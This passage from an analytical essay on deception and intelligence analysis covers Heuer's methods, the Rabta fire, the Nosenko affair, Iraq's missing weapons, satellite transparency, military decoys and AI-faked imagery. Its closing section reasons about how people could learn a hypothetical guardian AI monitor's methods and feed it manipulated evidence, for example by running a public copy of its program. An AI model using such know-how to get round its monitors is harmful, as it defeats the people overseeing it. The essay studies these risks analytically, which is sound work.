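Whaley also found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. The enemy believed all five fabricated sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so it was right once in ten cases, when tossing a coin would have been right about five times. A likely reason is that deceivers write false plans to match what the enemy expects, while a commander who wants surprise chooses a real plan that does not. Ten cases are very few, and historians may have remembered the mistakes more than the correct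 judgments. Still, the officers who rejected genuine plans were already on guard against deception, and this did not help them.

### How expectations shape the evidence

Heuer explains such mistakes with psychology experiments. Intelligence usually arrives in small, ambiguous pieces. No single piece seems important enough to overturn an analyst's view, so the analyst fits each one into that view and never examines them all together. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, American analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced assessments "in an assembly line fashion", according to an official post-mortem that Heuer cites.

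Early impressions also last. People who first see a picture badly blurred have more trouble recognising it as it comes into focus, so an analyst who has followed a problem from the start may judge it less accurately than a newcomer would. In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and were told how well they had done. The experimenters then admitted that this feedback had been arbitrary, but participants still believed they were as good or bad at the task as it had suggested. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may keep influencing an intelligence service after it learns who controls the agent.

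People also tend to treat a fairly reliable report as either certain or worthless. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports all being true, and each is 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 51 per cent. An analyst who has accepted each report as true will be much more confident in the conclusion than that.

Together these habits make it far easier to strengthen a belief than to change one. CIA researchers called this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who in 1862 had small units march about noisily to keep a cautious opponent believing that he faced a large army. Resistance to changing beliefs usually helps deceivers, but it hindered the British during the Second World War when they tried to discredit one of their own double agents in German eyes to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that the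 agent was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

Heuer doubts that telling analysts to be more alert helps much. Analysts who trust all the evidence less have to rely more on what they already believe, and will dismiss anything that does not fit as planted. Gehlen's office did this in June 1944, when it dismissed the real Soviet preparations in Belorussia as a trick. Collecting more evidence often makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer argues that expertise does not protect analysts either. The methods that have exposed deceptions mostly changed how analysts compared their evidence.

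### Ten years of photographs

From the late 1940s the Soviet Union built deep underground bunkers from which its leaders could command a nuclear war. It disguised two of the sites, near Chekhov and Sharapovo outside Moscow, as research facilities, and that is what they looked like in satellite photographs. Bruce recounts that in the early 1980s the US Air Force Special Studies Group, a unit that worked only on deception, compared ten years of photographs, looking for changes and oddities, and worked out what the sites were for.

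Bruce does not say which changes gave them away, but digging shows how such a comparison can work. Suppose a laboratory needs a basement of 5,000 cubic metres. Any single photograph of a few trucks removing earth would be consistent with that. But if the series shows that the trucks are still there after six years and have removed 200,000 cubic metres, most of the digging must have been for something else.

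An archive also helps against an opponent who knows the sensor, because it preserves photographs of a site that a builder may later change after learning what the camera can record. India's engineers returned equipment to the same place before dawn, but this would be much harder to keep up through a decade of construction. The archive method is slow, though. The Soviet bunker programme was more than thirty years old when the group made its discovery.

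### The fire at Rabta

In March 1990 a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta appeared to have burned. American intelligence published reports of the fire, which suggested that the plant no longer worked. An analyst fresh from the CIA's course on deception then re-examined the evidence and found that Libya had staged the fire. Bruce says the analyst used a new method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Heuer, who developed it, sets it out in eight steps:

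1. List all the plausible explanations, including any that nobody yet favours.
2. List the evidence, including evidence one would expect but has not found.
3. Compare each item with every explanation, to see which items help to tell them apart.
4. Set aside items that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Try to reject explanations. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.
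6. Ask whether the conclusion would survive if one or two crucial items were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, and not only the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would change the judgement.

At Rabta there were at least three explanations. A serious fire might have disabled the plant, Libya might have exaggerated a small fire, or it might have staged the whole thing. The third step, applied to the evidence that Bruce describes, gives this result:

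| Evidence | Serious fire | Small fire, exaggerated | Staged fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Dark marks on the walls | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ambulances at the scene | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The marks are paint | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| Burned tyres account for the smoke | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| The buildings show no fire damage | Does not fit | Fits badly | Fits |
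| The plant still works | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

The first three rows explain the original mistake. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence supports a fire will count smoke, scorched walls and ambulances as three confirmations, even though anyone staging a fire would supply all three. Only the last four rows can distinguish a real fire from a staged one.

The table also shows which doubts matter. Only the lack of damage distinguishes a staged fire from a small one, and an analyst might have misread that in a photograph. But the plant would still be working in either case, and a government needs to know that to decide how to respond. For the eighth step, the analyst could predict that chemical deliveries would continue if the plant still worked.

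Rabta is one success, described by an advocate of deception analysis, and the method has done less well in trials. In an experiment published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem and assigned some of them to use the method. Those analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent. The comparison in the table is still useful, but filling it in does not ensure that an analyst thinks of the right explanation or judges each cell correctly.

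### A false story in every channel

R. V. Jones, the physicist who led British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, argued that an observer does better to use several independent means of detection than to put the same effort into one. If the observer has only one channel, a false story just has to be believable there. If there are two, the deceiver must falsify or block both and make them agree. With five channels the observer can compare ten pairs, and one contradiction may be enough to expose the story.

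A deceiver must also give up more to falsify some channels than others. Libya could simulate a fire cheaply with paint and tyres, but it could not have made the plant look idle in every respect without stopping the production that the fire was meant to protect.

Jones used the same reasoning to recognise a true report. In November 1939 the British embassy in Oslo received an anonymous German document describing new weapons and radio devices. Many British officials thought it was a plant, partly because one person seemed unlikely to know so much. Jones's colleagues tested an electronic fuse component that came with the document and found it was good. Jones kept the report and checked it against other evidence during the war. Some details were wrong, but many proved right. The author turned out to be Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at Siemens who opposed the Nazis.

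The argument works only if the channels are independent. Suppose an observer gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each report of it is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the chance to 75 per cent. If all three repeat the same original source, they should count as one report and raise the chance to only 25 per cent, but an observer who counts them separately will still put it at 75 per cent.

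American intelligence made this mistake before the Iraq war of 2003. It received about a hundred reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Separate sources are just as dangerous when one adversary controls them all, as the British double agents had shown. An observer therefore needs to know where each report came from and who controls its source before counting how many reports agree.

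### The hunt for a master plot

An observer can also see deception where there is none. In November 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he would visit Jerusalem, and Israeli military intelligence judged that he was probably covering preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. Heuer suspects that such errors are common and that we hear little about them because historians have less reason to study a deception that never happened.

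In the CIA's worst case, suspicion of a defector lasted for years. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, approached the agency in 1962 and defected in 1964. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn, as did Tennent Bagley, an officer in the Soviet division, who came to regard Nosenko as part of a Soviet master plot to deceive the United States. The CIA held Nosenko in solitary confinement for about three years. Bagley's report on the anomalies in Nosenko's story ran to 885 pages, according to The Washington Times (2007).

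In 1976 the CIA had John Hart, a retired officer, review the case with a small team. Hart's report, which the CIA (2019) has released in part, concludes that Nosenko had been genuine from the start and that the doubts about him were "of our own making". It also describes how the theory affected the rest of the agency's work. Intelligence officers normally trust a report more when an independent source confirms it. But if the KGB might be directing every Soviet source, there were "by definition no longer any valid independent sources", and agreement between two sources could be a sign of the plot.

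Nosenko suggested, for example, that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Soviet diplomats in New York and Paris. The CIA already had reliable and independent evidence that both men might be open to an approach. In July 1964 the Soviet division cited that evidence as a reason to suspect that the KGB was offering them as bait. The division later made some attempts to pursue the two men, but Hart could not establish how serious those attempts were.

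Angleton also alleged that Oleg Penkovsky, whose photographs of missile manuals had helped analysts during the Cuban crisis, was spreading Soviet disinformation. Other CIA leaders resisted the allegation. If they had accepted it, the agency would have discarded some of its best evidence.

Nobody could examine Angleton's theory properly, because he never set it out in a complete written report. He preferred to explain it in conversation and showed his full evidence to only a few people. Bagley wrote a great deal, but relied on a technique he called "mirror reading", which Hart could not find defined in thousands of pages. The term may have meant believing the opposite of whatever a defector said.

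Senior officers told Hart that the theory had set back the agency's work against the Soviet Union by a number of years. The harm was probably large, since nearly all of the CIA's best Soviet sources before 1970 had volunteered, and the theory made volunteers suspect. It is not known how many other volunteers the agency turned away, and Hart's team had time to study only a few cases in detail. An inspector general's report of 1968 had already criticised the Soviet division for seeing the KGB everywhere and "practically never missing a trick".

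Bagley never accepted the verdict, and The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* maintains that serious questions about Nosenko remain unanswered. Hart points out that the Soviet Union had no record of infiltrating a major Western government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a successful infiltration might not appear in any record. His better evidence is that five specialists spent about six months on the files and found nothing that substantially supported the suspicions.

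Heuer feared that his position on Nosenko would prevent his promotion in operations, as *Remembering Richards J Heuer* recounts. That fear helped turn him towards the CIA's work on methods of analysis in 1975.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American analysts had better reasons to expect concealment than Angleton had. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme much larger than Western agencies had suspected, and Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its hidden chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept few usable records, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

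In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned the next month and visited more than 400 sites without finding stockpiles. After the invasion, American search teams found none either, apart from shells from before 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons and attributing the lack of evidence for them to Iraq's skill at hiding them.

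The commission gave an example from satellite photographs. Analysts had been treating a type of tanker truck at ammunition depots as a sign of chemical weapons, although such trucks could also carry water in case of fire. In the spring of 2002 they thought they were seeing more of these trucks. But the agencies had also begun to photograph the depots more often, so they would have recorded more trucks even if activity at the depots had not changed.

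Even Iraqi efforts to comply looked like concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the UN Security Council a recording of one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. An American military study, based on captured records and interviews with Iraqi officials, later concluded that the government had been clearing away traces of old programmes so that inspectors would have nothing to object to. A government may act the same way whether it is removing traces of an old programme or hiding a current one, and analysts interpreted Iraq's actions according to what they expected.

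The opposite rule, that finding no weapons means there are none, would have failed in India in 1998 and at Al Kibar in Syria. Analysts therefore still have to judge how likely they would have been to find weapons if there were any.

### Keeping a theory of deception testable

Heuer warns that once an analyst assumes deception, the assumption is "almost immune to disconfirmation". If an analyst treats finding weapons as evidence that a state has them, and finding none as evidence that it is hiding them, no inspection can count for or against the theory, because the analyst would reach the same conclusion whatever the inspectors found.

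If an analyst explains each empty visit by deciding that the state must be even better at hiding its weapons, the analyst's confidence that the weapons exist never falls. The analyst can avoid this by stating in advance how good the hiding is thought to be. Suppose the state's concealment would defeat nine out of ten visits to the places where the weapons might be. It would defeat all of twenty independent visits only 12 per cent of the time, so twenty empty visits should sharply reduce the analyst's confidence. The state may really be better at hiding than anyone thought, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

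Deception often leaves evidence because hiding something takes activity. At Rabta, for example, someone painted the walls and burned the tyres. Heuer considers it useful to ask what an observer would see if a suspected plan were real, how likely the observer would be to see it, and what to conclude if the observer doesn't. The same questions apply to a suspected deception.

Heuer returned to Nosenko in a 1987 article, "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment". The Washington Times, in a favourable review of Bagley's book, rates the article among the best rebuttals of Bagley's case. One of its tests is to weigh what the deceiver would have had to give up. Nosenko's information helped the Americans find dozens of microphones in their Moscow embassy, which is a lot to give away to make one agent believable. Another test is to derive predictions from the theory of a plot and see whether they hold up.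 Later KGB defectors described Nosenko as a real traitor, so anyone who still believed in the plot had to assume that these defectors were part of it too.

Simple rules about which evidence to trust do not replace these tests. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union, and found that in each case leaders had discounted specific signs of attack because they believed the enemy would not attack. He therefore recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer agrees that people are usually too slow to change their minds, but objects that Ben-Zvi did not study cases where leaders rightly ignored alarming signs. Always following this advice would produce more false alarms.

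Analysts are also drawn to deception as an explanation because a single hidden plan can account for many confusing events. But the same events can occur because governments blunder, officials disobey orders, or departments work at cross purposes. So an analyst who lists deception among the possible explanations should also list accident and incompetence.

Heuer suggested that for questions too large for one person, such as whether the Soviet Union was deceiving the United States about its missiles, a small staff should make the case for deception while other analysts made the case against. But by his own account of bias, people trained to watch for something tend to overestimate how likely it is. A staff assigned to look for deception will therefore tend to find it, so someone outside the staff has to judge the result.

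## Have constant imagery and machine analysis ended concealment?

In May 1998, American satellite passes over Pokhran were up to almost eight hours apart, and nobody examined some of the last pictures in time. Both weaknesses have since shrunk. If each satellite gets two usable looks at a site per day, five satellites provide a look every 2 hours 24 minutes on average, which leaves time to dig a little and tidy up. A hundred satellites provide one about every seven minutes, which is too short a gap for that work.

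Other sensors cover much of what cameras miss. They include radar satellites and drones that can circle over one place for hours. Many ships and aircraft also broadcast their positions to anyone with a receiver. Software can examine every picture as it arrives. *AI and ISR*, an online essay, points out that a truck-mounted missile launcher used to be safe largely because no team of analysts could search so much forest and open ground before it moved.

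### The hunt for nuclear weapons

The debate about transparency has centred on nuclear forces, because the states that own them have strong reasons to hide them well. A nuclear state deters attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive one. It can protect them in hardened silos or hide them in submarines and on trucks.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that hardening and concealment were both failing to protect nuclear forces. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Hiding had also become harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar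 satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process their data much faster. Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge, but conclude that survival through concealment "can no longer be assumed".

Israel's campaign against Iranian missile launchers in June 2025 gave this argument some support. Israel said it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the waves that followed. Satellites and software were only partly responsible, since Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military and had smuggled drones into the country. Two thirds of the launchers also survived, by Israel's count.

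Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make the search much cheaper. By the mid-2030s, Pimpale argues, AI could do most of the design and engineering of military hardware and cut the hardware's cost to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense constellation of radar satellites to locate missile trucks and look for the surface wakes that moving submarines leave in some conditions. Space-based lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres, but only in clear weather, and underwater drones would have to follow any submarine the satellites found. Pimpale's longer piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that better missile defences would let the attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

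Other researchers doubt that the sensors are good enough. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* models how an enemy might combine radar satellites with other sensors to follow missile trucks, and finds that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep the trucks safe today. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, adds that many countermeasures to radar satellites are cheap or already available.

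These objections concern sensors that exist or that engineers can foresee. In one paper, OpenAI considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, navies would face sensors they had not expected until long after the period covered by their current plans. This is a thought experiment and gives no evidence that such a speed-up is coming.

The two sides also apply different standards of success. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy can find and destroy each one with a probability of 95 per cent. On average five survive, and the chance that none survive is 0.6 per cent. Losing 95 launchers would be a disaster in a conventional war, but in a nuclear war the five survivors could destroy five cities, which may be enough to deter the attack. Better sensors can therefore ruin a conventional missile force long before they make a nuclear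 first strike safe. CSIS's model uses pessimistic assumptions about China's forces, yet China still keeps up to 22 mobile launchers after an American strike in the 2030s if they were on high alert. CSIS concludes that disarming a nuclear state remains very difficult.

### Geist's reply

People have long predicted the end of surprise. Wavell Room's *Sowing Darkness for Military Advantage* quotes George Henderson, a British officer, complaining in 1902 that people repeated "ad nauseam" that fast communications had made large surprises impossible. Henderson answered that armies could now assemble faster too, and that false reports travelled as quickly as true ones.

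Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a modern version of this argument in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a favourable review, explains why Geist thinks more sensors will not give a commander a complete picture. Some of the data may be false, so the observer needs a theory of which data to discount. It cannot safely get that theory from the data, because whatever it uses as a check may also be false. For example, a hundred more cameras would do little to help an observer that does not know what share of the tanks in its pictures are rubber decoys.

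Geist's other argument is about how much computation the observer needs. Suppose three satellites in turn photograph the same ten identical trucks, and the observer wants to follow each truck from one picture to the next. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second, and as many ways to match the second with the third, which makes about 13 trillion combinations. Adding five convincing decoys raises the number to about 1.7 × 10²⁴, more than a hundred billion times as many. Combining data from several sensors is NP-hard in general, as choosing the best public rule can be, and faster computers do not change that.

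Lin points out that this result holds for the worst case, which a real commander may seldom face. A truck cannot drive 300 kilometres in ten minutes, which rules out most of the 13 trillion combinations. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and is often far easier to compute. Geist's argument about false data is the stronger of the two, because extra computing power does not solve that problem.

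Geist also expects hiders to use AI. Another review of the book, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. A RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), develops the idea and advises the American military to use deception more. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such software would direct decoys, time movements for the satellites' blind spots, generate false radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Geist co-wrote the RAND report, so it is not independent support for his view.

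A hider has an advantage because it knows its own equipment. Lin notes that the hider can simulate an attack on its forces and test many countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet. Deliberately altering an object's appearance can also cause image-recognition software to misidentify it. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese army trains its troops to exploit this.

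Contradictory evidence can also mislead software that advises commanders. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions, but 0.48 when 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory. Some of this drop would occur with any adviser, human or machine, because contradictory reports contain less usable information. Developers have since released stronger models.

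### Wooden launchers and ordinary trucks

Decoys have worked in Ukraine even against drones, which can look at a target from much closer than a satellite. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Russia badly wanted to destroy. Russian drone crews mistook the copies for real launchers and passed on their positions. Ukrainian officials said Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies. The officials had a motive to exaggerate, but an American diplomat told the Post that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

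Russia has used decoys to confuse Ukraine's air defences. Ukrainian radar detects incoming attack drones, and in 2024 Russia began to send large numbers of cheap unarmed drones among the armed ones. In November 2024, the Associated Press reported that decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine. The defenders know about the decoys and are not misled about their numbers. But when they cannot tell whether a drone is armed, they have to use ammunition on it or risk letting an armed one through.

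On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones that Russia had not noticed. Russia could not hide the bombers, which stood in the open at airfields where any imaging satellite could photograph them. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near the bases and launched them remotely over Russia's own mobile phone network. One of the bases was in the Amur region, on the border with China. Russia had placed its air-defence radars to detect aircraft and missiles, so they were no help against trucks on a road, which anyone who saw them would have taken for ordinary freight.

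CSIS says that Ukraine prepared the operation for 18 months, so it had to keep the plan secret for that long and across a long distance. Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 planes, with at least ten bombers among those destroyed. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit and about ten destroyed. Russia could not hide the losses, because commercial satellites photographed the wrecks within days.

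### Bombers for the flight trackers

In June 2025 the United States used public flight data to mislead people about an attack on Iran. On 21 June a group of B-2 stealth bombers flew west from Missouri over the Pacific. According to Aviation Photo Digest, amateurs could follow them because their refuelling tankers had their transponders on. The bombers also checked in with air traffic controllers once they reached the ocean, according to Borger (2025) in *Pentagon Elaborate ruse made Tehran look wrong way*.

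Observers concluded that the bombers were going to Guam. Reuters' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (2025) reports that experts thought the United States might be positioning them for a later strike. Capaccio's *Decoy stealth bombers and Tomahawk missiles* reports that people also read the move as pressure on Iran to negotiate. Both interpretations fitted the White House's statement two days earlier that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. Meanwhile seven other B-2s were flying east with very little radio traffic. After 18 hours in the air they bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

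General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the press that the western group was "a decoy" and that very few people had known about it, according to a transcript in Pacific Island Times. The defence news site TWZ says that the planners designed the ruse to spread through the online tracking community, though many details remain secret. Almost everything the trackers reported was true, since bombers really were flying west, but they wrongly assumed that the bombers they could follow were the ones that mattered. A plane with its transponder off does not appear on a public tracking map, so the trackers could not tell from the map that anything was missing.

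It is unclear how far the ruse misled Iran. PBS reports that the bombers met no Iranian fighters or missiles, but there are other possible reasons for that. Israel had spent nine days attacking Iran's air defences, and B-2s are hard to detect by radar. The United States has also acknowledged using cyber capabilities in the operation, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Satellite pictures from 19 June show a line of cargo trucks outside the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, so Iran probably expected an attack at some point, and any surprise was mainly about the date.

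### Withheld and faked pictures

Commercial satellites have made outsiders better informed, but governments can ask the owners to hold pictures back. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to images that the American government buys from Maxar, an American company, and restored it within days. In 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, the American company Planet Labs delayed its pictures of the Middle East by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reports that the American government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Planet's new policy covered pictures taken since 9 March, and the company expected it to last until the end of the war.

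The restriction cut off satellite images to people who had no other source. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* notes that news organisations lost one of their few tools for checking strikes in places reporters could not safely reach. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) gives the example of the strike on a school in Minab. Iran could inspect damage on its own territory without a satellite, but it needed images of American bases to learn what its missiles had hit. The restriction may also have denied it that information, unless another country supplied the images.

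In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth picture of an American base in Bahrain. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position. The "after" picture contained extra buildings, and Google's detection tool found a digital watermark from Google's AI, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

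Fact-checkers quickly identified this picture as fake, but a picture known to be fake can discredit a true claim. Anyone who then concluded that the American bases were unharmed would have been wrong. AAP cites a report that two missiles had struck the base in Qatar, and genuine satellite pictures showed damage to the one in Bahrain, including to the white dome in the faked picture.

Withholding real satellite images makes fakes harder to check. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that Planet's two-week delay in releasing images left people without recent ones to compare with fabrications. An old image was enough to expose the Tehran Times's fake, which copied it too closely, but checking whether a building is still standing requires a recent image.

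Reports of deception can also be false. Pictures that spread online in 2026 supposedly showed that Iran had painted images of aircraft on the ground to draw American and Israeli strikes, but Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found that Iran had not confirmed this.

### What has become harder to hide

Large, fixed structures that take a long time to build are now much harder to hide. Researchers outside government found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite pictures, which only a few governments could have done during the Cold War. Each new satellite also adds to the archive of pictures that analysts can check a disguise against.

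A roof still blocks a satellite camera's view, though. Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images* includes a satellite picture from 1 February 2026 of a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan, one of Iran's nuclear sites. The picture shows that someone had been working there, but the roof hides what they were doing under it.

Small things are easier to hide, even important ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks of June 2025. A few vehicles could carry that much. After the attacks, the agency said it could no longer verify where the uranium was. Satellites had photographed trucks at Fordow, but a truck looks much the same from above whatever it carries.

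Better pictures have done least to reveal intentions. In early 2022 commercial satellite images let anyone see the camps and vehicles of Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. American and British intelligence concluded that Russia would invade, while French and German officials doubted it until very late. Both groups knew about the troops but disagreed about whether President Vladimir Putin would use them. The Americans also had secret sources on Russian plans, which probably helped them more than additional photographs would have.

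The date of an attack is hard to discover for a similar reason. Preparing a large force takes weeks or months and leaves plenty to photograph, but once the force is ready, a leader can order it to attack within hours. A government that cannot hide its army can keep it near the border until the enemy is used to seeing it there. The enemy will then have very little warning of an attack, even with many accurate pictures of the army.

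## Would a guardian AI with public methods be fed manipulated evidence?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical advanced AI that watches for catastrophic threats to humanity and acts to prevent them. Armies, spy agencies and regulators watch for particular things in particular places, but a few writers have proposed watching the whole world for anything that could destroy civilisation, with AI doing most of the monitoring. Nobody has built a guardian, so any conclusion about how people would try to fool one is an inference from the history of human observers and from tests of current AI models.

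### Two proposals for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city with materials that anyone can get. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. Governments would therefore have to catch these people while they were still preparing.

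Bostrom illustrates this with the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that transmits all the time. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If they detect something suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend building it, and leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the danger of tyranny.

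In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed giving a machine much more power than this. His AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. For up to 200 years it would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a far more intelligent AI safely, and then hand over control. A follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, adds that people might use such a system to block the creation of that more intelligent AI forever.

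The two proposals differ in how much they assume about what the AI would see. Bostrom says surveillance would work only if the preparations take long enough, are observable, and differ from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. The Panopticon has safeguards against people who take off their tags and officers who abuse the feeds, but none designed for a wearer who acts out a harmless scene for the camera.

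Goertzel assumes that the guardian AI would see almost everything. He answers the objection that worldwide surveillance is too difficult by saying that the technology is advancing fast and that everyone may soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. When he considers the objection that someone might secretly build a more intelligent machine, he compares the AI to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. But that supervisor can see the whole room, and chimpanzees, unlike people, could not use AI of their own to prepare a deception.

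### How its methods would become known

A government that arrested people on an AI's advice would have to justify the arrests in court, and defence lawyers would ask how the AI had reached its judgement. The public would probably demand that explanation too before accepting the system. Goertzel wants an open, international and democratic project to develop the AI, because people might otherwise suspect its builders of adding a secret command that made it obey only them.

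Secrets would also leak. In 1998 American intelligence agencies completed their first comprehensive estimate of how hostile states hid things from them and deceived them. It covered ten states, according to Bruce, who was then executive secretary of the agencies' committee on the subject. One of its main findings was that foreign knowledge of American intelligence was growing and that states used it to develop countermeasures. Spies and press leaks had been important sources of such knowledge in the 1980s. In 2000 the committee responded with a strategy for all the agencies that included better security and new methods of collection and analysis.

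The agencies chose the ten states from those they considered the greatest threats, so the estimate does not show that everyone under observation responds this way. It is still relevant to a guardian, which would also look for the most dangerous parties.

People could also learn a guardian's methods by watching how it reacts. When an officer in Bostrom's system asks a wearer to explain something, the wearer learns which action attracted attention. Bostrom suggests a variation in which each suspicious feed is sent to 100 random citizens, with the wearer's identity hidden, and passed to the authorities if at least ten want an investigation. If one citizen in a thousand were willing to tell outsiders what they had seen, about one feed in ten would reach such a person (1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5 per cent).

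A deceiver would therefore have most of the five kinds of knowledge set out earlier. Everyone would know that the sensors existed. If the sensors recorded continuously, knowing when they were on would be of little use, but people would discover which areas they missed. The law would list the forbidden acts, and court cases would gradually reveal the signs the AI looked for.

The largest change would be in the fourth kind of knowledge, how the observer turns signs into a judgement. If the AI's program were public, an adversary could run a copy and see what judgement it produced from any set of evidence. MI5 had to send Garbo's reports, then wait for decoded messages to show how Germany had received them.

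The adversary would find it harder to learn the guardian's current beliefs than its methods. A copy of the guardian would reach the same conclusions only if it had the same evidence, and the adversary would lack billions of the guardian's recordings. But the adversary could infer some of those beliefs whenever it saw the guardian act or fail to act.

### Who would try to fool it

India's engineers, MI5 and Volkswagen were very different, but each knew how an observer was watching, had much to gain from a wrong conclusion, and could produce one with little effort relative to the gain. A guardian would create the same situation on a larger scale, since its judgement could decide whether a person went to prison or a state kept a weapon. It is therefore reasonable to expect manipulated input, meaning evidence that someone has altered, staged or withheld to change the observer's judgement, wherever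 the stakes are high and faking is easy. This inference assumes only that some people would treat a guardian as people have treated weaker observers.

Most attempts to mislead a guardian AI would probably come from people hiding things like an affair, a trade secret or a tax fraud. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want to cause a global disaster, which seems right. But a system that recorded everything would give the far larger number of people with something to hide a reason to learn how to mislead it, and someone planning mass murder could copy the tricks that worked.

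Penalties and random checks would discourage many ordinary cheats, as they do in inspection games, but not the people Bostrom fears, because by assumption no penalty deters them. A random check helps against these people only if it finds their preparations in time.

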